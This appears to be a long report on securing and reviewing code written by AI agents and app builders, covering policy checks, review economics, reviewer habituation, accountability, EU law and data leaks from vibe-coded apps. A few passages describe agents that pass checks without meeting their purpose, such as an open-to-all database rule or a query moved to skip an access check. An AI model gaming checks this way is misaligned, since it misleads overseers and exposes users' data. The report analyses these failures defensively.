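The drop-table rule applies only to changes that someone submits for release, so it would not have prevented Lemkin's loss, because his agent acted on the live database directly. For the rule to be effective, permissions must let only the release system change the database. Even then, the rule would miss a command that empties a table without dropping it, or one that deletes the column holding every customer's phone number.

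An agent can satisfy the rule about row-level security without protecting the data. If it turns the feature on in a Supabase database without adding any access rules, the database refuses ordinary visitors' requests and the app stops working. The agent gets an error message and may fix it by adding an access rule that lets everyone read everything. The policy check passes because row-level security is on, but the data is as exposed as before. A stricter check would also reject access rules that apply to everyone unless a person had marked the table as public. A team that adopts the check late also has to run it once on its existing tables.

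### Rules that protect the program's structure

Teams often agree that certain work must go through one part of a program. On the booking site, every page might have to get customer records from a single module that checks who is requesting them. An agent building the owner's bookings chart could bypass that check by querying the database directly, because that takes less code, and the chart would still be correct.

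An architectural rule can enforce the agreement by blocking any change in which a file outside the customer module contains a command that reads the customer table. Similar rules can stop the interface from changing invoices directly or an agent from adding a second login system. The error message should name the approved method so the agent can correct its work without asking anyone.

Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, once had a fault of this kind. Compagna (2026) explains in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that the program served its error log as a static file, and static files bypassed its login check, so anyone on the network could read the log. When Endor Labs set this as a task, Fable 5.1 found the bypass in the code and used a page that required a login instead. No other combination of agent and model on the leaderboard had fixed the fault. A rule banning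 static files from the group of addresses that included the log would have caught it, whichever model wrote the code.

But somebody has to choose the structure first and write the rule, which is hard for an owner who has never looked at the code. An agent can also obey the rule and still defeat its purpose. It might move the chart's query into the customer module, where the rule allows it, but leave out the check on who is requesting the data. The team also has to update the rules whenever it changes its design, or they will block good work.

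### What no scanner can know

All these checks compare a program with a pattern or a written rule, so they can't determine whether a permission is the one the business wants. Suppose the booking site lets every receptionist read every customer's notes. That may be convenient at a hair salon, but identical code could cause a serious breach at a clinic, where the notes may contain diagnoses.

Some of the vulnerabilities on Georgia Tech's list involve this sort of confusion. One part of OpenClaw was meant to accept messages only from a list of approved senders, but it accepted them from anyone if the list was empty. An empty list could reasonably mean that nobody has permission yet, or that the owner hasn't set any restrictions. Another part checked approved senders by their display names, which people can change, so an attacker could get in by using an approved person's ID as their display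 name. A reviewer has to know what the list is for to recognize either fault.

If a business writes down what it intends, automated tests can check some of it. The owner of the booking site could list each kind of user and what they may do: customers may cancel their own bookings, receptionists may cancel any booking, and only the owner may issue refunds above $100. An agent can turn the list into tests that log in as each kind of user and try both the allowed and the forbidden actions. The owner still has to get the list right, including easily overlooked cases such as a receptionist who left last month and still has a login.

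### Asking the model for secure code

The easiest precaution is to ask the agent to write secure code. The SusVibes study by Zhao and colleagues measured how much this helps by giving SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet the same 186 tasks with three different instructions. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages.

| Instruction | Working solutions | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
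| A general reminder to consider security | 106 | 22 |
| Identify the likely security risks first, then write the code | 93 | 27 |
| Avoid this particular type of flaw, which the researchers named | 103 | 28 |

Having the agent think about the risks first produced five additional secure solutions but 13 fewer working ones. It picked about seven types of risk for each task but often left out the one that mattered. Even when the researchers named the type of flaw, 75 of the 103 working solutions contained it, and the hidden security tests caught all 75. This strongly supports external checks, although those tests existed only because someone had already found and fixed the flaw. The experiment did not include an ordinary scanner, which would have had to find the flaws without knowing about them in advance.

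Claude 4 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones probably make better use of security instructions. But Endor Labs also tells its agents to follow security best practice, and the best one still wrote secure, working code for only 36.9% of the tasks.

There is less evidence on asking a model to review its own work. In Veracode's July tests, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, passed 56% of the time, compared with 51% for other models. Veracode suggests that the extra reasoning works as an internal code review, but the benefit is small, and the two groups of models may differ in other ways. Anthropic's search of well-tested projects suggests that a separate agent instructed to attack the code may do better.

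Asking an AI for secure code and a security review is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, but a confident answer can lead developers to skip the other checks. Jha and colleagues cite research in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code while feeling more confident about its security. An agent can also run an external scanner after each edit and correct what it finds, as long as the same scanner runs again in continuous integration, where the agent can't switch it off.

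The remaining flaws are expensive to find. Fable 5.1's run on Endor Labs' benchmark cost $672 in AI charges, or about $10 for each secure solution. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that human review of the results would cost about $7,800, because nobody can tell which solutions are secure without reading them all. Endor Labs sells tools meant to reduce this work, so it has a reason to emphasize the cost.

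## When a person must review the code

Reading everything an agent writes can take far longer than having the agent write it, so a team must choose which changes a person reviews. The choice depends partly on the purpose of the review, because programmers read each other's code for other reasons besides finding faults.

### What review is for

Review has four main purposes: finding defects, judging the design, spreading knowledge of the code, and making someone answerable for it. Suppose an agent submits the feature for cancelling appointments. A reviewer might notice that the code never checks whose appointment it cancels. They might also object that the 24-hour limit is in three files, since someone will eventually change only two of them. Having read the code, the reviewer can fix it later without starting from scratch. Their approval also records who agreed to release it to customers.

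| Purpose | What tests, scanners and AI reviewers can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | Much of the search | Recognizing faults that depend on knowing the business |
| Judging design | Enforce written rules and point out duplicated code | Choosing the rules and guessing what the program will need next year |
| Spreading knowledge | Explain the code to anyone who asks | Learning it |
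| Making someone answerable | Record who requested and approved a change | Accepting the consequences |

When one agent reviews another's work, no employee knows the booking system any better afterwards. Nobody can dismiss or sue an agent either.

Reviewers seem to notice when a change has no responsible author. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests from people and from AI. Their technical reasons for stopping a review were much the same for both. But when they were still unsure about a change, they were more likely to withhold approval if AI had written it, and they wanted a clear statement of who owned the AI-written code. These are reported judgements, so the practitioners may be less strict when they are busy. One reviewer quoted in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) won't start reviewing a mostly AI-generated pull request if no human can explain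 or maintain it.

### More code than people can read

If a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, 200 lines, about what a programmer used to write in a day, take 40 minutes. The 2,000 lines a day that Willison describes take 6 hours 40 minutes. If five programmers each produce that much, reading one day's code takes more than 33 hours of reviewers' time. One person would need over a year and a half to read the million lines that the Bun translation added.

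Repetitive code is faster to read, but AI-written code can be slower to read than its tidy appearance suggests. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied what programmers have written about this on engineering blogs and Reddit. They used AI to label a random sample of 3,100 articles and discussion threads, then developed a theory by hand of how coding agents change review.

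In most of these accounts, the trouble starts when agents multiply the code each developer produces while the number of reviewers stays the same, so reviewers skim or lose the motivation to review well. Polished code also makes them less careful. No person formed the intention behind the code, so reviewers have to infer it and have nobody to ask.

Agarwal and colleagues present the theory's 67 cause-and-effect links as hypotheses for others to test. The writers they studied include many early adopters and companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of the documents.

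Some figures from working teams fit this account. LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026) describes a year-long study of 3.52 million changes at one large company. AI-generated changes led to 1.92 times as many blocking review threads, which are discussions that people must settle before a merge. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In the survey, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and two thirds said that pull requests had grown. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI code reviewer and so benefits if review is seen as a bottleneck.

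Developers may review code without fully understanding it. In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent and not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Stokel-Walker reports that in the Undo survey of engineering leaders, 35% of AI-generated code reached production before the team fully understood it. A release record can therefore show an approval for every change even when much of the code went unread.

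*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that some reviewers have started to ask for large generated changes in small stages, because a change that touches many files quickly takes a lot of effort to review. Reviewers can then reject a bad approach after 200 lines instead of 5,000, although the total number of lines stays the same.

### Whether reviewers stop looking closely

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that people become less careful as they get used to agents. The study followed 400 people on GitHub who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during seven months of 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict.

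The reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on particular lines, down from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Those whose approval rates rose most tended to have the largest drop in comments.

All of the agents received updates that year, but Yu and colleagues found some evidence that better agents don't explain why reviewers approved more of their code. The pull requests didn't get smaller, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. In the same projects, reviewers became less willing to approve code written by people. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, also found the effect of experience after accounting for date and pull request size.

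Better code could also explain this pattern, because a careful reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more often and write fewer comments. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality, and nobody had planted known faults in it, the way Anthropic planted dangerous commands in approval prompts. Their result gives a team reason to check its own reviewers, but it can't show how many defects the reviewers in the study missed.

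Oversight has improved on a cruder measure, whether anyone reviewed the code at all. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for code written by people. Both studies can be right, since more changes may get a review while each review gets more superficial. The comparison with human code also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

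Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, rechecking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval rates alongside the defects that were found later. A team could also occasionally plant a known fault in a change it has blocked from merging and see who finds it.

### What AI reviewers catch

The curl project has tried most uses of AI in review. Worthless AI-generated reports led its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, to close the reward programme, but AI tools also found flaws that everything else had missed. Reporting on Stenberg's February 2026 talk, Brockmeier called the tools "a mixed bag" in *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026). The reports improved from about March, and Stenberg describes the new situation as "high quality chaos" in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Good reports still take up the maintainers' time, because somebody has to assess each one and fix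 the fault.

Maintainers get good results when they run the tools themselves. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that three AI scanners led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and that probably a dozen or more of those bugs were published as vulnerabilities. Such tools still make mistakes. Of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in a report from Anthropic's Mythos, only one was real, and its severity was low. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with barely any false alarms. The model was evidently better at recognizing bugs than at judging whether they threatened security.

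The curl project uses AI for two separate jobs, scanning old code and reviewing proposed changes. In *A human in control* (2026), Stenberg writes that AI reviewers are "simply not good enough" to replace people, who catch other things and keep a change on track. He also reports that in a complicated change, the AI reviewers often find another issue or two after the humans have no more objections. Most of these remarks are worth acting on. People and AI reviewers apparently miss different faults, which is a good reason to use both.

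Another advantage Stenberg lists in his slides is that an AI reviewer's remark is easy to dismiss when you disagree. That is true for someone who has maintained curl for decades, but a beginner has no basis for disagreeing and may let the agent "fix" correct code.

General figures on accuracy are less reliable. In one document that Agarwal and colleagues collected, the writer claims that CodeRabbit catches about 82% of planted bugs with a 15% false positive rate. It is unclear whether the 15% is a share of the tool's comments or of the sound code it examined, and the second would mean far more false alarms in a codebase with few bugs. Another writer complains that automated review catches style problems but misses faults that appear only under load. Academic studies cited by Agarwal and colleagues also found that AI reviewers' comments on agents' code are mostly about style. The link between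 AI review and better quality and security is one of the few in their theory that they left open.

In the survey Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. A model can find some of its own mistakes, but its earlier reasoning makes others harder to find. Konstantinou and colleagues found that a model's tests caught more faults when it wrote them in a fresh conversation. Review comments may differ from tests, but Epoch's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work suggests a similar problem.

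An agent that reviews its own work should therefore at least do so in a new conversation that includes the original request but not the first agent's explanations. Using a different model may help more, though two models can miss the same errors. Neither kind of review will catch that the package refund breaks the contract unless someone supplies the contract.

### How much review a change is worth

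A simple rule compares what a review is expected to save with what it costs. A person should read the change when

p × r × L > c

- p is the chance that the change still contains a serious defect after the automated checks
- r is the share of such defects that a review catches
- L is the loss if the defect reaches production
- c is the cost of the review

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.5%, r is 50% and c is $50, the cost of half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. That is enough time to review 150 lines at the reading speed assumed above. The review then pays for itself if the possible loss is more than $50 ÷ (0.005 × 0.5) = $20,000. The possible loss from rewording a button is far below that. A change to the payment code that could lose $500,000 justifies spending up to 0.005 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $1,250 on review.

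| Situation | p | r | c | Review pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.5% | 50% | $50 | $20,000 |
| Stronger automated checks | 0.1% | 50% | $50 | $100,000 |
| A riskier kind of change | 5% | 50% | $50 | $2,000 |
| A change ten times as long, with no more defects | 0.5% | 50% | $500 | $200,000 |
| A quick skim | 0.5% | 10% | $10 | $20,000 |

The skim costs a fifth as much as the careful review and catches a fifth as many defects, so both break even at the same point. The careful review is still the better choice for the payment change, because it would save $1,250 on average for $50, while the skim would save $250 for $10.

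The rule can also help decide whether to add another reviewer, as Amazon did for its most important systems. If a second engineer catches half of what the first one missed, the second review of the payment change is worth $625, still far more than $50. This assumes that the second engineer reads the code independently, since someone who approves it because a colleague did contributes almost nothing.

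The loss, L, depends on the other safeguards. If a change can't damage shared data, releasing it to 1% of users first may reduce L a hundredfold and so make reading the code less worthwhile.

The biggest practical problem with the rule is that nobody knows p. If a team carefully reads 100 similar changes and finds no serious defect, the true rate could still be about 3%, six times the figure in the example. The team would need about 600 clean changes to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, assuming the readers missed nothing. A team should try a high and a low estimate. If p could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%, the threshold for a $50 review runs from $100,000 down to $5,000, so a change that could lose $50,000 might or might not be worth reading, but reading it anyway costs only $50.

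The rule also leaves out the slow decay of a program's design. A third copy of the 24-hour limit causes no loss on the day it goes live, and neither do the next 200 shortcuts, so the rule never requires anyone to read them. It leaves out the value of what the reviewer learns as well.

Harm to other people is also easy to leave out, but L has to include customers' losses, even those the business will never pay for. If a booking site leaks data, the owner may lose a few customers, while a customer whose abusive former partner learns the time and place of an appointment could lose much more. A business that a single loss would close also has reason to review more than the rule suggests, because the rule relies on an average.

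### Reading everything, some of it or none of it

Programmers disagree about how much code people should read even when they agree about the arithmetic.

Stenberg makes a good case for having a person approve everything. He points out that writing code is the easy part for curl and that the real task is maintaining it for decades. He knows most of the program and thinks this helps him find bugs, support users and keep the structure sound. Agarwal and colleagues describe how a team can lose such knowledge. Superficial reviews weaken people's understanding of the code, which makes their next reviews worse. Programmers call the growing gap between what a codebase does and what anyone understands of it "comprehension debt".

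Curl can follow this rule because it has only about 176,000 lines of code, which one person could read in 15 weeks at 300 lines an hour. The effort is worthwhile because curl runs in more than twenty billion installations, so a serious defect would do great harm. A company that adds 10,000 lines a day can't do the same with its existing staff. If it keeps the rule anyway, people will probably approve code they haven't understood, and their approvals will make the code look safer than it is.

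The argument for using risk to decide which changes a person reviews is that reviewers have limited attention and most changes can't do much harm. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the area should review changes to payments, authorization rules, database structure and interfaces that several teams share, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Most of CodeRabbit's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company counts the defects each engineer introduces, and an engineer who releases risky changes without asking for a review must have a person review every change until their record improves.

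It is hard to tell which changes are risky without reading them. In the survey, 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how much a change could affect. A policy check can automatically send an engineer every change to the payment files. It will miss the owner's bookings chart, which can expose the customer list, so the rule should also cover any code that reads personal data. Reading a random sample of the changes labeled low-risk would show how often that label is wrong and give the team its own estimate of p.

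Peter Steinberger and StrongDM's team don't read the code their agents write. According to Michels and colleagues, Steinberger doesn't follow the progress of individual tasks either, and tries to line up new ones faster than his hundred or so agents can finish them. The best argument for working like this is that an hour spent on a good test protects every later change, not just the one a reviewer could have read in that time. Reviewers can also get tired or start trusting the author. When agents produce thousands of lines an hour, money spent on hidden test scenarios, copies of outside services and automatic rollback may well prevent more harm than the same money spent on reviewers.

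But tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Maintainers in METR's study read AI-written fixes that had passed the tests and found that some broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem. StrongDM has published no defect rate, and Steinberger's account of his own workflow is no substitute for one. Even Sumner, who had more than a million automatic checks, read much of the Bun translation himself.

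No experiment has compared the three approaches on similar software. For most teams, reading by risk looks best, because it puts people where a mistake would do serious harm and doesn't require them to keep up with the agents. It may also be quicker. The programmers in Agarwal and colleagues' study report that changes wait longer when a person must sign off on every one than when only the important ones need it. Reading nothing is reasonable for a leaf node that handles no personal data and that the team can easily replace. Having a person approve every change makes sense for a small program that a great many people depend on.

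### Who answers for a merged change

Open-source projects have had to decide early when a person must review AI-written code because they accept code from strangers. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line that names the AI tool and model they used. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. That person must review the AI's code and take full responsibility for it.

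The project behind the Rust programming language bans "vibecoded" contributions. Michels and colleagues believe it was the first open-source project to use the word in a policy. Debian, which publishes a widely used version of Linux, chose a looser rule in 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban* that Debian rejected a ban and left disclosure voluntary, but made contributors accountable for reviewing and testing what they submit.

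All three rules depend on contributors being honest, since nobody can tell from the code whether its sender has read it. A label still helps a reviewer anticipate the kind of mistake to expect, and it lets researchers such as those at Georgia Tech trace published vulnerabilities to AI tools. A ban on unread code is harder to enforce, but a maintainer can ask the contributor to explain a difficult passage and close the pull request if the answer is poor.

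Companies also have review rules but apply them unevenly. According to heise's *AI code increasingly leads to production failures*, only half of the technology leaders CloudBees surveyed believed that their company always applies its formal review process to AI-generated code, even though 92% were confident the code was ready for production. Of those surveyed, 62% had increased automated testing and 30% had added manual checks.

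The technology leaders CloudBees surveyed did not agree on who is accountable when AI-generated code fails. In its report, *81% of Enterprise Technology Leaders Report Production Failures from AI-Generated Code* (2026), 46% of the 213 respondents held the chief technology officer or head of engineering ultimately accountable for AI-related failures, and 12% had a dedicated governance function. The stated margin of error is eight points, so the 46% figure could be anywhere from 38% to 54%.

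Respondents to the survey that Kerner describes placed accountability lower in the organization. When asked about a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges, about 48% held the person who requested it accountable, and 14% the person who approved it. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so both answers could be sensible. An executive can be responsible for having a sound process while an engineer is responsible for a particular change.

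Holding someone responsible after an outage achieves little if they had no time to read the change or no power to stop it. It would be more useful to record before each release who can halt it and who will respond when something breaks. This may also improve the review. Some programmers in Agarwal and colleagues' study report that people read more carefully when the team doesn't accept "the AI did it" as an excuse.

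### What EU law requires of sellers

A customer in the European Union usually doesn't have to work out whether a company's engineer or executive was at fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Under the directive, someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. They have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability by showing that an AI wrote the faulty line or that a careful engineer reviewed it.

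The directive covers death and injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. Financial loss or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself for a claim under the directive. A customer who gets $200 back instead of $240 would have to rely on contract or consumer law, and a leak of the customer list falls mainly under data protection law. Records of testing and review can matter in a product liability case, because a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

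The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, sets security requirements that apply before anyone is harmed. It covers connected devices, installed software and any online service these products need to work. It usually doesn't cover ordinary websites, so it probably wouldn't apply to the booking site, though it would apply to a booking app for phones.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it. Most of the act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep a list of the software components they use, and test and review security regularly. They will also have to fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years.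 Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Neither law requires a person to read every line. A seller who leaves code unread will still need to know what is in the product, show how they assessed its risks, and be able to repair it years later. Both laws exempt free open-source software developed outside commercial activity. They make no exception for inexperience, so someone who vibe codes a phone app and sells it under their own name is its manufacturer, even if they can't read the code.

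## Apps built by people who cannot read code

Someone who can't read code can't do the checks a professional team would do. Customers of app builders such as Lovable, Replit and Bolt therefore depend on the builder's default settings and on what they can learn by using their app.

### From a description to a web address

Suppose the secretary of a running club asks an app builder for a sign-up form for the Sunday runs. An agent writes the page that members will see and creates a database table for their answers. As Michels and colleagues describe, the builder runs this code in a sandbox that the secretary can open at a web address. The secretary tries the form, asks for a bigger button and a reminder email, and clicks to publish. The builder then hosts the app, so the secretary doesn't have to manage a server.

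The page runs in each visitor's browser and reads and writes records directly in a database. Lovable's apps most often use Supabase, as Moltbook did, so everything depends on the row-level security rules. In simplified form, the agent might write either of these:

```
Rule A: a visitor may read a row if TRUE
Rule B: a visitor may read a row if it belongs to the signed-in user
```

Rule A lets anyone on the internet read every member's answers. The form works the same way under both rules when the secretary tries it, and someone who has never seen such a rule might think "TRUE" means the protection is on.

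Escape, a company that sells security testing, says in its *Methodology* that it is vital for users to review these rules themselves, but admits that inexperienced ones may struggle. The secretary could ask the agent to explain the rules but has no way to judge the answer. Michels and colleagues cite a study that uses the term "vulnerable developer class" for such people, who can produce working software but can't debug it, secure it or recover it after a failure.

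People who can't read code can also get stuck on ordinary bugs. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe asking an AI tool to fix a display that showed no results. Each attempt added hundreds of lines of code and didn't fix the problem. They then read the code and found a simple mismatch between the page and the server, but someone who can't read code would have had to keep asking the tool.

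People who cannot read code can still test their app from outside, by opening it while logged out or by creating two accounts and checking whether one can see the other's answers. This catches some leaks, but a page can hide records that the database would still send to anyone who queried it directly.

### What the scans counted

Three security companies have scanned large numbers of published apps. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports Red Access's results, and Escape describes its own scan. Cornelißen's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) summarizes a scan by Crissy Field, a Hamburg firm that worked with the newspaper Handelsblatt. All three companies sell security services, so they benefit from alarming totals. The audit of 200 apps that Jha and colleagues cite is probably the one in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026).

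| Scan | What it covered | What counted as a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Access, May 2026 | About 380,000 public "assets" made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify | Sensitive company data that anyone could open | About 5,000 assets, or 1.3% |
| Escape, October 2025 | 5,600 public apps, mostly from Lovable | Serious flaws detectable from outside, such as missing access rules | 2,038 flaws, plus over 400 exposed secrets |
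| Audit of 200 apps, 2026 | A sample from 984 deployed code repositories | Flaws that AI agents found in the code | At least one in over 90% of apps |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | Records with email addresses, sent without a login | 7,403 projects, or 21% |

The percentages measure different things, so ranking them would be meaningless. Red Access looked for apps that were open to the public, whether or not their code had a fault. It found them through Google and Bing searches, according to PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*. Replit's Amjad Masad replied that "public apps being accessible on the internet is expected behavior". Base44 said that owners had deliberately made two of the apps public, and complained that Red Access had withheld the addresses needed to check the rest.

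Some owners certainly didn't intend the exposure. Axios itself verified that anyone could read a British cabinet supplier's conversations with customers and a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. But the number of apps exposing sensitive data is uncertain. Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* quotes a Wired report that 5,000 apps had virtually no login or other security and that about 40% of them exposed sensitive data. That would be about 2,000 apps, less than half the number Axios reported.

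Sources also disagree on how many apps Escape scanned. Michels and colleagues put the number at roughly 1,400, which would mean about 1.5 serious flaws per app. Escape itself reports 5,600 apps, for an average of 0.36, and its figure is the better one to use because Escape ran the scan. Neither average is the share of apps with a serious flaw, since one app can have several. Escape avoided intrusive attacks, so it probably missed some flaws. It also left out sites it could identify as health-related or educational, where a leak could be especially harmful.

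The audit's figure of over 90% is the highest partly because its agents could examine the source code and went through each app four times. An attacker can't always reach a flaw in the code. People who keep their code in a repository may also know more about programming than the club secretary, so the result doesn't measure the apps that non-programmers make.

Crissy Field warns that its figure is not a leak rate, because some of the email addresses were public contact details or test data. Its sample came from a web archive and doesn't represent all Lovable apps. Still, it found more than 1,000 records with passport numbers and over 200,000 chat messages from one forum. Loupia (2026) reports in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* that in September 2026 another security company, UpGuard, could read 16,326 Supabase databases without logging in, and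 that more than half contained personal data.

Thousands of apps evidently expose other people's data, but the secretary can't use these counts to estimate how likely the club's form is to do the same. Nor do the counts show that non-programmers do worse than programmers. In *18th March 2024*, Willison (2024) described how researchers found about 124 million unprotected records in 900 apps built on Firebase, a Google service that also lets web pages access a database directly. This was a year before anyone used the term "vibe coding", and Willison blamed development teams. Only 24% of the owners the researchers contacted fixed the fault, so warning people after they publish seems a poor substitute for preventing the mistake.

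### What Lovable and Replit do by default

Dor Zvi, chief executive of Red Access, doubts that anyone can "educate the whole world around security". He told Axios that his mother uses Lovable, and he doesn't expect her to think about access rules. The app builder's default settings can handle some of those rules for her.

A researcher found that strangers could read the databases of 170 of 1,645 Lovable apps, according to a post that Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) lists beside the official entry for the flaw. In 2025 Lovable disputed the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Lovable still tells customers that they are responsible, but it now checks much more for them.

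| Safeguard | What the companies do now | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private publication | Replit lets users make an app public or private; Red Access says some builders make apps public unless the user changes a setting | The maker may not know that the app is public |
| Managed login and payments | Lovable can refuse passwords that have leaked elsewhere, and has optional checks for sign-in and paid features | A user who logs in correctly may still see other people's records |
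| Row-level security | Lovable flags tables without rules and rules that let everyone in; Supabase has tightened its settings for new projects | Existing tables keep their old permissions |
| Secrets kept off the browser | Lovable spots keys that users paste into the chat and helps store them on the server; Replit checks the files its agent changes | A check may not recognize an unusual key |
| Scans before publishing | Both companies run one automatically | The maker can often publish despite a serious warning |

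Lovable introduced its automatic scan in June 2026, according to Fla's *Lovable adds automatic security scanning before publishing*. The scan takes 10 to 15 seconds and covers the database's access rules, packages with known vulnerabilities, and functions that outside AI assistants can use without signing in, but not the app's own code. Lovable's advanced checks examine that code for mistakes such as an administrator's function that checks only whether the user is logged in. The advanced checks are free to run, but the maker usually has to start them, and only Enterprise customers can schedule them.

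When the automatic scan finds a critical problem in an app that uses Lovable's built-in database, the maker can publish anyway or ask the agent to fix the problem. An administrator can block publishing in such cases, but Lovable turns blocking on by default only for new Enterprise customers. Blocking is also optional on Replit, according to its *Project Security Center*, although an Enterprise organization can require it for every app.

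The strictest settings therefore go to the organizations most likely to have security staff, while the club secretary gets a warning and a button to ignore it. A builder could block only the clearest cases, such as a table of email addresses that any visitor can read, and ask the maker to confirm in plain words that strangers should see it. It could still let makers ignore other warnings, since a false alarm shouldn't hold up a launch.

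It is unclear how much these safeguards have helped. Lovable and Replit describe their checks but do not say how many exposures they prevent. Crissy Field's data, from December 2025 to September 2026, covers apps from before and after Lovable's new scan, but Cornelißen gives only one total. He concludes that little has changed since May, when Christopher Helm found that almost half of the Supabase databases behind a group of German websites were open. The two samples are too different to show a trend. A company such as Lovable could measure the effect of a new default by comparing how many apps published in the month before and the month after it send private records to a stranger.

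### What an employer can do

Zvi's team found the exposed apps while looking for AI tools that its customers' employees were using without permission. An employer with the same problem needs to start by listing the apps its staff have made and recording each one's owner, its purpose, the data it holds and who can open it. Cornelißen advises including internal tools and prototypes that gradually became part of daily work.

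Software can help fill in the register. On Lovable's Business and Enterprise plans, administrators can see every project in the company's workspace, including unchecked ones. Lovable ranks the projects by urgency and flags published ones that have no owner. Replit also shows vulnerabilities across a workspace. Neither view includes apps that employees made with personal accounts, so the employer has to rely on people to report those.

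The UK's National Cyber Security Centre's 2023 guidance covers "shadow IT", technology that staff use without their employer's knowledge. It advises against blaming these staff, because blame would make their colleagues keep quiet about their own tools, and suggests finding out what need the approved tools failed to meet. The guidance predates vibe coding but fits it well, since an employee who built a rota app may have first asked the IT department for one.

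The employer should also approve the data that these apps may use. A sales assistant could have a read-only copy of the product list for experiments, but no key to the live customer database. The rule has to cover what people type into the chat as well. The April 2026 fault in Lovable's own service also exposed users' conversations with the AI, according to OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database. An employee who pastes in fifty customer records to show the agent the format has shared them with the AI service, even if the app never goes online.

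An engineer should review an app before it gets users outside the company or starts to hold personal data. Crissy Field recommends checking the access rights, the connections to other systems and the separation between users' accounts, and repeating these checks after any major change. For a small app, the checks are far less work than reading all the code. If the engineer finds that strangers could read personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may require the company to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it. The register should therefore name someone who can take the app offline the same day.

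### The case for leaving personal tools alone

Rules like these would make no sense for most of what people build for themselves. If a personal budget app adds up a column wrongly, the error affects only its maker, who can check the total against a bank statement. Nobody would have paid a programmer to write the app, so the realistic alternative is a spreadsheet or nothing. Waseem and colleagues worry about technical debt elsewhere, but they consider vibe coding well suited to internal tools, early ideas and trial versions, where speed matters more than long-term stability.

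The exposed apps that Red Access found included one that a couple used to plan a holiday in Belgium. It showed their hotel and dinner reservations to anyone who came across it. The leak mattered because a burglar could have learned when they would be away. But it affected the people who had chosen to make the app, and a private setting would have prevented it. Requiring an engineer's approval would have been more trouble than the app was worth.

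The argument is weaker for a personal tool that can affect other people. An app that reads its maker's email holds messages from hundreds of correspondents who never agreed to the risk, and one that sends messages can embarrass the maker in front of them. An internal tool with only one user may still contain every customer's address.

### When an app has outgrown its maker

Three questions can help a maker notice when this has happened:

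- Who gets hurt if a stranger reads everything in the app?
- Who gets hurt if the app is wrong or stops working?
- Who would notice a fault, and could that person repair it?

The maker can no longer manage the app safely once a fault in it could seriously hurt someone else and nobody involved could find and fix that fault. Like the four questions about coding tasks, this is an unvalidated rule of thumb.

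The running club's form at first collects names and email addresses. A year later, after a member has an asthma attack on a run, the secretary asks the agent to add a box for medical notes.

| | Names and email addresses | With medical notes |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger reads everything | Members get unwanted email | An employer could learn that a member has epilepsy |
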